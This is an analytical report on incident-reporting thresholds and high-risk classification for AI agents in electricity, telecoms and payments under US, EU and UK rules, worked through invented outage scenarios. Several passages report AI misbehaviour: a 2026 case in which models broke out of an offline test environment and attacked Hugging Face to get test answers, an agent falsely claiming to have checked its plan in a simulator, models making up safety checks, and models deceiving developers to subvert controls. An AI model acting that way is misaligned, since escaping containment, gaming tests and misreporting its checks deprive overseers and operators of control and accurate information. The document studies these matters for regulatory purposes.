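The outage is unlikely to count as a cyber incident. DOE-417 defines a cyber event by unauthorised access to computer systems, and the statute behind CIRCIA refers to incidents that jeopardise systems "without lawful authority". The utility had authorised this agent to draft plans, and a dispatcher approved the plan. If an attacker had fed the agent false data, the same outage could count under both rules. An operator that waits for its security team to recognise an AI failure may therefore fail to file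 reports required under the ordinary outage rules.

NIS2 would probably apply if the event happened in the EU. Its definition of an incident covers any event that compromises the availability of services offered through network and information systems, so it does not require an attacker. The directive sets no threshold in megawatts or customers for electricity, but national rules set some of these thresholds. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires authorities to consider how many users an incident affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers. An outage of this size would plausibly be significant under both directives, which would then require a first notice within 24 hours.

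The telecoms version of the event is clearer. If an agent's faulty plan cut off 180,000 phone users for 50 minutes, the total would be:

180,000 × 50 = 9,000,000 user-minutes

That is ten times the FCC's threshold, so operators of most kinds of network would have two hours to notify the FCC. The threshold multiplies users by minutes, so a short outage can qualify if it affects enough people and lasts at least half an hour. The separate trigger for emergency-call facilities also matters, because a count of user-minutes could miss an outage like the one at Optus in 2025.

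A bank would have to do more work to classify the same event. Suppose an agent's mistake stops 180,000 customers from making payments for 50 minutes. That passes DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients but not its threshold of two hours' downtime. Since the incident must pass two of the six thresholds, the bank would look at the others, which include costs above €100,000 and damage to its reputation. Press coverage can be enough to count as reputational damage, so two banks with the same fault could classify it differently if a newspaper wrote about only one of them.

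None of the AI rules clearly requires a report of this event. The EU code of practice covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and the event caused none. It also covers infrastructure disruption, but only if it is irreversible.

California and New York set a very different test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the two states and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. One of these is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), that harm must also result from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading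 the control of its developer or user. An agent that makes a mistake while following its instructions does none of these. Even if the faulty plan had blacked out a region for a week and killed 60 people, this category would probably not cover it. A separate category for loss of control that causes death or injury might, but a bad plan that a dispatcher approved does not fit that category well.

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly use even higher thresholds of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures for a catastrophe. In August 2025, xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical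 infrastructure. These thresholds help developers decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards, but they do not oblige anyone to report an incident.

The invented outage is far below all of them. It leaves about 267 megawatt-hours of demand unserved (320 megawatts for 50 minutes). At an illustrative cost to customers of $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the total would be about $2.7 million, and it would take roughly 375 such outages to reach $1 billion. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model had never come near a catastrophic outcome while a utility was reporting an outage involving that model to the Department of Energy.

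### Can a restored outage be irreversible?

Assuming the AI Act classes the agent as high-risk, its infrastructure category covers this outage only if the disruption was both "serious" and "irreversible." The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would set a fairly low bar for "serious", since disruption to social and economic activity can be enough, but a much higher one for "irreversible." Its examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, financial records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace.

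On these tests the invented outage is serious but reversible, even if some of its effects are permanent, such as a factory's loss of a batch of medicine or a patient's cancelled surgery. The Act applies "irreversible" to the disruption of the infrastructure's management or operation, and it has separate categories for harm to health and property. If any permanent loss counted, almost any outage would qualify and the word would be redundant.

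The test measures how long the damage lasts, which is a poor guide to how many people lost the service. That is still odd for a law that is partly about essential services. In April 2025 a blackout hit most of mainland Spain and Portugal, and grid operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. AI did not cause it, but if it had, the disruption would not have been irreversible under the draft, though any deaths would have required a report under another category. If an AI agent's switching plan instead destroyed a large transformer that takes three years to replace, that could count as both serious and irreversible, even if other lines picked up the transformer's customers within a minute.

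The Commission wants an initial report within two days even if nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible. This helps with a damaged transformer, which engineers may need a week to inspect, but makes no difference to a 50-minute outage.

Article 73(9) may further narrow what companies must report under the AI Act, excluding even irreversible disruptions. It limits reporting to breaches of fundamental-rights law where an equivalent EU reporting duty already applies. In its draft guidance, the Commission reasons that electricity, water and similar sectors already report under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, so providers of AI systems in those sectors would report only rights violations under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reads the draft the same way. The Commission's example is an AI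 system that decides whom to disconnect during a power shortage and systematically picks low-income areas. Under this interpretation, the provider would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act, but not a failure of the same system that destroyed a substation.

The Act's wording does not clearly support this. The exemption applies where the *provider* of the AI system is subject to equivalent reporting duties. A utility that builds its own agent is subject to such duties, but an integrator that sells agents to utilities may not be, in which case, on a literal reading, it would still owe the two-day report. The Commission's draft also seems inconsistent, because under an earlier passage a severe outage already reported under NIS2 also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible.

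The dispute matters because the two reports contain different information. A utility can tell its regulator that a switching plan failed, but it may not know why the model wrote the plan or who else uses that model. An operator should not assume that the authority overseeing AI will learn of an outage because the energy regulator has. The operator can use the Commission's reading for planning, but that reading comes from a consultation draft, and a court could prefer the literal wording.

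### Near misses, slow decline and small faults at several operators

Three changes to the example put it out of reach of most of these rules.

In the first, the dispatcher notices the mistake and rejects the plan, so nobody loses power and the US outage rules don't apply. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised a service but did not, and lets operators report one voluntarily. The EU code of practice defines it as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the code's text, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a model provider reports data on near misses only as part of its report on a serious incident, so it doesn't have to report them if no serious incident occurs. Even if one does, the provider can leave near misses out of the first version of the report.

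The Critical Entities Resilience Directive might reach further, since it covers incidents with the "potential to significantly disrupt" a service. A broad reading could include a dangerous plan that somebody stopped at the last minute. But operators are unlikely to report every error that their ordinary review catches, and national authorities are unlikely to want them to.

The fourth category in the state AI laws requires no harm, so it could cover some near misses. It probably would not apply here, even if the agent had falsely claimed to have checked its plan in a simulator. The category covers deceptive techniques that a model uses against its *frontier developer* to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and the agent would have deceived a utility. The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard to argue from one false statement about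 a switching plan.

In the second variation, the agent slowly gets worse. The utility keeps adding equipment that the agent handles badly, and over eight months the average time to restore power after a fault rises from 60 minutes to 75. The utility still reports its largest outages and gives storms as the cause. The decline itself triggers no report, because the grid and telecoms rules apply to one event at a time. The European Commission lists a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an AI incident or malfunction, but a provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the serious harms. The utility's yearly averages would show that outages got longer, but not why.

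In finance, DORA's detailed rules partly address this problem. A firm must treat repeated small incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the usual criteria. A fraud model that fails in the same way every few weeks could qualify, but a steady rise in wrongly declined payments might not, because it can't be clearly divided into separate incidents. The firm also has to recognise the shared cause, which is difficult if each failure looks routine.

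In the third variation, five utilities use the same model, and after an update it makes the same mistake at all of them on the same afternoon. Each loses 70 MW and 40,000 customers for 40 minutes. The combined loss of 350 MW and 200,000 customers is larger than in the original example, but each utility's loss is below the DOE-417 and NERC thresholds. A single grid operator overseeing all five might add the losses together and treat them as one incident, but probably nobody would if the utilities were in different parts of the country.

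Telecoms is different because the FCC's threshold is low enough that a fault of this size must be reported. If five phone companies each had 40,000 users cut off for 40 minutes, each company would lose 1.6 million user-minutes and have to report. The FCC would have five notices to compare, but finding the common cause might still take a while because the notices need not name the AI model.

The model provider is in the best position to connect the five faults, but the AI rules do not require it to report them. The EU code lets a provider combine "multiple similar serious incidents" in one report, but each incident must be serious on its own. Five small, reversible faults therefore do not qualify, even if they clearly point to the same update.

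So the near miss goes unreported almost everywhere, unless an authority reads the Critical Entities Resilience Directive very broadly. The slow decline goes unreported outside finance, and possibly within it. The five simultaneous faults would be reported to a regulator in telecoms but could easily go unreported in electricity. The AI rules would add no reporting duty in any of the three variations.

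### The case for high thresholds

Regulators have good reasons not to require reports of every incident. When CISA proposed a broad definition of a reportable incident, companies objected that it would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The objection can be right even though companies have an interest in reporting less. In its AI Act draft, the European Commission similarly describes the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out information that no authority would need to act on.

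AI agents could produce a very large number of near misses. California's grid operator receives about 700 outage requests a day. If an agent handled that many requests and made a mistake on 1% of them, and reviewers caught every mistake, the operator would have seven near misses a day, or about 2,500 a year. Most would be trivial, such as a wrong date or a misread abbreviation. A regulator that received 2,500 separate reports a year from each large operator would probably stop reading them and miss any that mattered.

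Reporting also takes time from the people restoring service. In the invented outage, the person who knows enough to complete the DOE form may also be trying to reconnect 180,000 customers. An AI report would add to existing reporting duties. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

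A strict duty to report could also make operators look less carefully for failures. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if the assessment creates the duty to report. The same could happen with near misses. If a rejected switching plan means paperwork and a call from the regulator, dispatchers may correct the plan without reporting it.

### The case for low thresholds

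Governments usually learn of a large outage, such as one of 320 MW, from the news before they receive a report. Arnold and Llerena make the same argument about AI laws. If companies report only mass death or enormous damage, the government learns little that it doesn't already know. They also object that some triggers require a company to establish deception or increased catastrophic risk before it reports, even though part of the report's purpose is to help find these out.

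An incident in July 2026 tested the state laws. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to have no internet access when the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under the state laws. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, including to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the EU rules covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

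The break-in was a security incident, which is easier for the EU code to cover than a bad switching plan. But it shows that a model can do something new and alarming without coming close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Infrastructure operators should expect the same, since a model that makes up safety checks will probably do so many times before a made-up check causes an outage.

Near-miss counts are also the only figures that can show a model getting worse while human reviewers still catch its mistakes. Suppose reviewers reject 2,500 bad plans one year and 5,000 the next, from the same number of requests. If neither year has an outage, the operator's outage reports will look identical. Yet the agent's errors may have doubled, which would give reviewers twice as many chances to miss one. The rise doesn't prove this, because the reviewers may have become more careful, but it is a reason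 to investigate.

In aviation, NASA has collected this kind of information since 1976 through a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other staff. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the US aviation regulator generally does not fine people for unintentional violations that they promptly report to NASA. The system is useful because it reveals problems that several crews have met separately, such as a confusing runway sign. A faulty update to a shared AI model is a similar problem, since each operator sees only part of it. The system does not give reliable accident rates, because people choose what to report.

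Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals have conflicting designs and policy goals. An emergency alert should have a high threshold and a short deadline, so officials can treat each one as urgent. A report meant for learning can arrive months later and contain far less detail. Arnold and Llerena suggest a version of this for AI developers, with light reporting duties for a wide range of incidents, more demanding disclosures for narrower categories, and periodic reports that companies can combine and anonymise.

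For infrastructure, it might be enough for operators to report each quarter which model and version they used, how many of its outputs staff rejected for safety reasons, and what the worst few would have done. A body that received these reports from many operators could notice five utilities having trouble with the same update, even if none of them had lost 300 MW. But the totals would mean very little if one utility counted every misread abbreviation while another counted only plans that would have cut off customers. Regulators would first have to define which rejections count, and as with the 300 MW rule, what gets reported would depend heavily on the threshold they chose.

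## Deciding whether the AI is legally a safety component

Most duties in the AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For an AI system in a grid, a water network or a phone network, the classification usually depends on whether the system is a "safety component". The Act leaves that decision first to the system's provider, which for infrastructure is often the integrator, not the model provider. An operator should check the provider's decision, because it determines how much testing and documentation comes with the product.

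The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, but the Commission does not appear to have published a final version yet. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, though judges may take them into account.

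In July, after the draft was written, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the definition of a safety component. Anyone using the draft's examples therefore has to check them against the new wording, which may lead to different answers in a few cases.

### Three conditions

An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if all of these hold:

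1. Its provider intends it for use as a safety component.
2. It helps to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. The organisation using it is a designated critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The Commission introduces the test as having two conditions and adds the third further on. The law firm McCann FitzGerald treats all three as required in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) and points out that the same system falls outside the rules if a non-designated company uses it. Suppose two neighbouring electricity distributors buy the same AI system, which disconnects overheating transformers. If only one of them is a critical entity, only that company's system is high-risk, although a burning transformer is equally dangerous in both places. Governments may also keep designations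 secret, so the vendor might not know which customers are critical entities.

The second condition has some surprising gaps. Its electricity category leaves out hydrogen, and its gas category leaves out oil. It also excludes safety components for nuclear energy production, because other EU law covers nuclear safety, but it could cover the parts of a nuclear plant that transmit electricity. Some systems that fail the test can still be high-risk if they are safety components of products, such as radio equipment, aircraft or trains, that need independent safety checks.

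### What counts as a safety function

The first condition causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission lists six safety functions and would class a system as a safety component only if it performs at least one of them:

| Safety function | The Commission's example |
|---|---|
| Detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm | Noticing abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure |
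| Detect a need for maintenance or inspection that may directly lead to harm if nobody acts | Finding worn parts |
| Prevent physical harm | Blocking a start-up after abnormal behaviour |
| Control or limit possible harm | Adjusting how part of the infrastructure works |
| Reduce the consequences of harm | Triggering a safe stop |
| Control or supervise another system that performs a safety function | Watching that system through sensors in real time |

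For most of these functions, the AI has to directly protect the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure. The harm also has to be physical, so a violation of someone's rights does not count. This is close to how functional safety engineers understand failure. A tool that could only interrupt the service falls outside the draft's test. For example, the Commission excludes a traffic-analysis system even though it acknowledges that the system "may affect the availability of services".

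Optimisation tools fall outside the definition of a safety component for the same reason. A program that finds a cheaper way to run a pumping station is meant to save money, while separate devices keep the pressure within safe limits. The Omnibus added a version of this exclusion to the Act. Systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components.

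Tools used only for cybersecurity fall outside the definition because the AI Act's recitals distinguish cybersecurity components from safety components. The Commission's examples include decoy systems that attract attackers and tools that detect stolen data. Software that looks for intruders protects computers, which other EU laws cover, even though an attack on a water plant can injure people. If an AI agent can also respond to an intrusion by shutting down a pump, its provider would have trouble arguing that it has nothing to do with physical safety.

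Under the Commission's draft, whoever assesses a system should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm anyway, so the engineering around the AI can change its legal status in borderline cases. Human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within the draft's list of high-risk uses, but it may help a provider claim a separate exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expect that exemption to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a preparatory task.

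The draft's examples do not always fit these principles. The draft excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, although detection is the first safety function in the list. It excludes predictive maintenance for gas pipelines because independent safety systems keep working, but includes a system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges, even though the Commission describes that system as an additional safeguard the bridge can operate without. It also includes a real-time translation tool for transport staff, an obvious use for a language model, because the tool helps drivers and control centres understand each other. It is hard to see how translation protects the physical integrity of a road more directly than an outage warning protects a grid.

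### The electricity examples side by side

The draft is most specific about electricity, and its examples cover many of the tools that utilities are now buying:

| AI system | High-risk? | Purpose or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control around a site | Yes | Direct protection of the physical infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical functions | Yes | Covers load distribution, grid stability and shutdowns |
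| Anomaly detection that a human operator checks | No | Only adds to the information behind a decision |
| Warnings of an approaching outage | No | One precaution among several; staff decide what to do |
| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| An assistant that recommends actions and predicts consumption | No | No direct safety function |
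| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | No | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Checks on photographs of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

The two anomaly detectors are the hardest to tell apart because both look for unusual patterns in grid data and inform a person's decision. The human check can't be the deciding factor, since the Commission has said that human involvement doesn't change the classification. The best explanation for their different classifications is probably timing. The high-risk detector concerns decisions about the grid's present state, while the excluded one's results might, for instance, feed into later improvements to the grid. But the Commission does not limit the excluded detector to later use, and it also excludes outage warnings, which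 staff may have to act on at once.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also doesn't cover cases where the system misses a real problem. The Commission notes that no outage results "even if the system wrongly indicates impending outages". That is true of a false alarm, at least if staff don't make a harmful switching decision because of it. But if dispatchers have got used to relying on the warnings, a missed one may delay the switching that would have prevented the outage.

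The Commission's most far-reaching exclusion is the forecast of imbalance, which is the difference between the power generators supply and the power customers use. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the market, affect grid stability and lead to problems with the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecast because the link to harm is indirect.

A simplified case shows how such harm could arise. The system forecasts a 400-megawatt shortage for the next 15 minutes, when supply and demand are in balance. Battery owners, who earn money by helping in a shortage, supply an extra 400 megawatts. The grid now has a 400-megawatt surplus, and its frequency rises. Grid operators keep reserves for errors like this, so customers would normally notice nothing. But if another fault had already used up the reserves, the same mistake could contribute to an outage, even though the AI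 does not directly control any grid equipment and every battery owner responded sensibly to the forecast.

### What the July amendment changes

Under the AI Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers any of these. The Omnibus kept both criteria. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the second can cover systems that seem at first to have nothing to do with safety.

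The infrastructure part of the draft concentrates on the first route. The European Parliament and Council gave the second more prominence by adding that a system is a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even if people use it only for optimisation or convenience. This makes some of the Commission's exclusions less secure, because an optimisation tool's purpose is no longer enough to exclude it. Someone also has to consider what would happen if the tool failed.

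The effect of this depends on how a court interprets "would". The imbalance forecast probably falls outside the definition, because its errors endanger people only if several other things also go wrong. A provider could also argue that the Act's entry on infrastructure covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and that this wording doesn't easily fit a danger nobody intended. But if only intended safety functions counted, the second half of the definition would have almost no effect on infrastructure.

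The AI agent that drafts switching plans for a utility is harder to classify. Its provider would probably call it a drafting aid, similar to the excluded assistant that recommends actions. But a bad plan could leave a line live while someone is repairing it, which could cause injury much more directly than a misleading forecast. The provider could reply that a dispatcher approves each plan and that crews test a line before touching it, and the draft's point about backups supports this. A utility would still be wise to treat the agent as high-risk. Doing so unnecessarily would create some extra paperwork, while wrongly treating the agent as excluded could leave the utility using a dangerous system without the checks that the law requires.

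Splitting the task among several agents would not avoid the classification, because the Commission assesses linked AI systems, explicitly including agents, as a whole when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. This matters for products like Genie, the set of agents at California's grid operator. Most of Genie's work looks informational or organisational, so a European version would probably not meet the draft's test. The agent that monitors critical outages as conditions change would need a closer look.

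### Telecoms and payments

Public telecoms networks count as critical digital infrastructure, along with cloud services, data centres and several internet services. But the draft excludes most of the AI that telecoms companies use to run their networks. Its examples of AI without a direct safety function include tools that optimise networks, forecast network load, handle fault tickets or answer technicians' questions. Its only high-risk example in the digital category is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

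The AI Act separately lists AI that evaluates emergency calls or sends out ambulances as high-risk. An AI system that decides which caller needs help first is therefore high-risk, but according to the draft, one that optimises the network carrying those calls is not. Yet a network failure can also lead to deaths, as the 2025 Optus outage did. If an AI system's malfunction could block emergency calls, a lawyer would have good grounds under the amended Act to argue that the system is a safety component. Telecoms companies should therefore not rely on the Commission's example for a tool that can change how the network routes emergency traffic.

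Payment systems are not on the list, so AI used in them fails the second condition even if the payment company is a critical entity and the AI is essential to its service. The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but that category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A fraud model that wrongly declines thousands of card payments is therefore not high-risk in either category. The EU regulates its effect on the service mainly through DORA, which applies to AI in the same way as to other software. The data centre that runs the payment system could still contain a high-risk AI system, such as one controlling the fire alarms.

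### When the rules apply and what they require

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses in critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as radio equipment, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the rules. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

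Systems already on the market by the start date are exempt from the new rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect a city-owned utility if it counts as a public authority.

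The exemption was easier to apply when a product stayed the same for ten years. Companies replace foundation models far more often, sometimes because the provider withdraws the old version. Switching an agent to a different model could well be a significant change in its design, while a small update might not be. A utility that relies on the exemption should therefore record each version it uses and what changed. The exemption concerns only the legal date, and an old system can be just as dangerous as a new one.

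The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and ensure the system keeps logs. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it reaches suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It needs a quality management system to support all of this. Before selling the product, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the requirements. Providers of infrastructure systems do this assessment themselves, because biometric systems are currently the only uses on the Act's list that can need an outside assessor.

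The organisation using the system has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

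Almost none of these requirements apply to a system outside the high-risk category. The provider of an excluded outage-warning tool doesn't have to produce the technical file or accuracy evidence that the Act requires for high-risk systems, but the operator may still need that information to meet its duties under NIS2 or the electricity rules.

### The United States and Britain

American law has no equivalent classification for AI in infrastructure. NERC's standards are largely technology-neutral. Their main cybersecurity test is whether the loss or misuse of a computer would, within 15 minutes, affect equipment that the grid depends on. The effect counts even if that equipment has a backup. An AI tool that dispatchers rely on from minute to minute could therefore fall under the standards, even if it only gives advice and the EU's draft would exclude it.

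The cybersecurity standards lead to controls on access, software changes and recovery but, unlike high-risk status, do not require anyone to show that a model's advice is correct. They can still restrict AI more than the EU rules do, because their limits on cloud services can rule out a model altogether.

Federal advice on AI is voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines, *Mitigating AI Risk*, left operators to account for their own circumstances. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026), a two-page concept note, sets out plans for more specific advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The planned "profile" will apply NIST's general AI risk management framework to infrastructure. It is meant to help operators explain to developers what they need, including predictable behaviour,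 a safe response to failure and a gradual loss of performance instead of a sudden collapse.

The note does not sort systems into legal categories. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and optimisation systems that alert supervisors as conditions worsen. The EU draft would generally leave out both kinds of tool. The American approach is broader in this sense, but operators are not legally required to follow it.

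Britain also has no general AI statute with a high-risk list. The NIS Regulations don't require a British grid company to decide whether its AI is a safety component, but they do require it to manage the risks that the AI creates for its network and information systems. There is no official list of excluded tools, or of tests that every risky tool must pass, for the company or its regulator to rely on. A British vendor that wants to sell to designated operators in the EU still has to work through the EU's classification.

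### Is the European test too narrow?

The Commission has good reasons to keep the category of safety components small. Almost any software at a utility can affect the service. If that were enough to qualify, a tool that checks photographs of meters might need the same documentation as one that shuts down a turbine. Some companies would stop using helpful tools because of the cost. If they dropped systems like Entergy Louisiana's, which finds failing transformers, the grid could become less reliable. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, says the Commission resisted pressure to read the category broadly.

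The narrow test also fits engineers' existing testing methods. They can define the dangerous condition that a safe-stop system must detect, create it on a test bench and measure how often the system responds. They cannot test an imbalance forecast as cleanly, because its effect depends on how traders and battery owners react. And an operator remains responsible for the service under the infrastructure laws, however the AI Act classifies its tools.

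The Florence School of Regulation reports that researchers and companies often call the definition excessively narrow. Its example of an important use left out is demand-side management, in which utilities get customers to change when they use power. An AI system that made a million electric cars start charging at the same moment could cause serious trouble without involving any protective equipment. The AI Act's recital on infrastructure mentions disruption to social and economic life as well as danger to life and health, which is hard to reconcile with a test based mainly on physical integrity.

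EU law also does not fully make up for the missing checks after something goes wrong. The Florence School points out that the AI Act contains no liability rules. The EU's product liability law now covers software but not every loss, so a grid company whose network is damaged by a faulty AI tool may have to rely on national law. The outcome could then differ between countries.

The critics' case is strongest where a person reviews the AI's output before it can cause harm but has little chance to catch a mistake. A planner who receives a poor demand forecast for next summer has months to compare it with other forecasts, but a dispatcher who receives advice during a fault may have two minutes and no second source. The draft treats both tools as decision support. A better test would consider how long the person has and what else they can check. The Commission could include this test in its final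 examples without extending the rules to every chatbot and meter checker.

The Commission notes that operators buying a system may demand that it meet the high-risk standard, whatever its legal status. Doing so would make sense for any tool whose advice staff must act on within minutes.

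## Dividing duties between operator, integrator and model provider

An operator can ask a vendor to meet the high-risk standard, but the vendor may not be able to do it alone. The company that trained the model holds much of the evidence, and the vendor may not have a contract with that company.

Infrastructure law binds the operator, who can watch what an AI tool does but can't inspect how another company trained and tested the model. AI law mainly binds the companies that make the model and the product, which know more about how the tool works but may not know where it is running.

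An AI system's high-risk status depends partly on whether its operator is a designated critical entity, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, the operator need not tell the vendor that it is designated. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a list of critical entities would help a saboteur. But it means the vendor's legal duties depend on a fact it doesn't know, unless it builds to the high-risk standard for every customer or the operator demands that standard in the tender.

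The model provider may be even further away. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a cloud company hosts models from several developers. An integrator that buys access this way has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the developer. Agents add suppliers that nobody chose in advance. If a utility's agent looks up a storm forecast on a public website, the website's owner may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system.

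### What infrastructure law requires of the operator

NIS2 requires organisations to manage the security risks in their relationships with direct suppliers. They must consider each supplier's vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. For most utilities, the direct supplier is the integrator, so the directive does not clearly require them to assess the integrator's own suppliers, such as the model provider, and gives them no right to information from those suppliers. AI development is not among the sectors that NIS2 lists. Selling access to a model over the internet could arguably count as a cloud service, which NIS2 does cover, but this reading appears to be untested.

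In the United States, NERC's supply chain standard, CIP-013, requires a grid company to have a plan for buying its more important control systems. The plan must address, among other things, whether vendors will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the company will check that software updates are genuine. The standard explicitly excludes the actual terms of the contract and whether the vendor keeps to them, so a company that asks for notice of incidents and doesn't get it can still comply.

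Both sets of rules are about cybersecurity, but an AI tool can start giving worse advice after an update without a break-in or a software vulnerability in the usual sense. The vendor could keep every promise that CIP-013 encourages a utility to seek and still not tell the utility about the problem.

DORA is much stricter about contracts. A bank's contract with any IT supplier must describe the service and its expected performance, say where the supplier will process data, and require the supplier to help during an IT incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and a transition period if the bank leaves. A supplier that refuses these terms can't lawfully get the business, which gives banks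 leverage that utilities lack. Large cloud companies responded by publishing standard DORA additions to their contracts.

### What AI law requires of the suppliers

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to businesses that want to build the models into their own systems. The documentation covers each model's capabilities and limitations, its acceptable uses and the technical means of integrating it. The European Commission can now enforce these duties with fines, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

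The model provider's documentation goes to the integrator, so a utility gets it directly only if the utility builds its own system. The documentation is also general. A statement that a model handles long documents well is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that the model can draft a safe switching plan.

The code of practice sets out further duties for providers of the most advanced models, including a commitment on who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four concern the provider's internal organisation. A utility may benefit from a better-run supplier, but the commitment gives it no named contact or right to information.

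When the final system is high-risk, Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires its provider and the suppliers of its components, including models, to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The Act doesn't say exactly what the agreement should contain. Schnurr sees some benefit in this flexibility but warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. (Technology companies including Microsoft and Apple supported or contributed to the research series, though he alone is responsible for the conclusions.) The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would probably help small integrators most. The Act requires an agreement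 only for high-risk tools, and the draft guidelines place most of the AI that utilities are now buying outside that category.

### When the customer becomes the provider

A customer can take on the provider's duties without making any AI itself. According to the European Commission, this happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

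The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a utility buys a general office assistant and its engineers connect it to temperature sensors so that it can disconnect overheating transformers. If the utility is a critical entity, it has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to manage the risks, compile the technical file and carry out the conformity assessment, which a specialised vendor would otherwise have done.

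The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and hand over the necessary information. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that ignores such a restriction takes on a provider's duties but has no right to the original provider's help.

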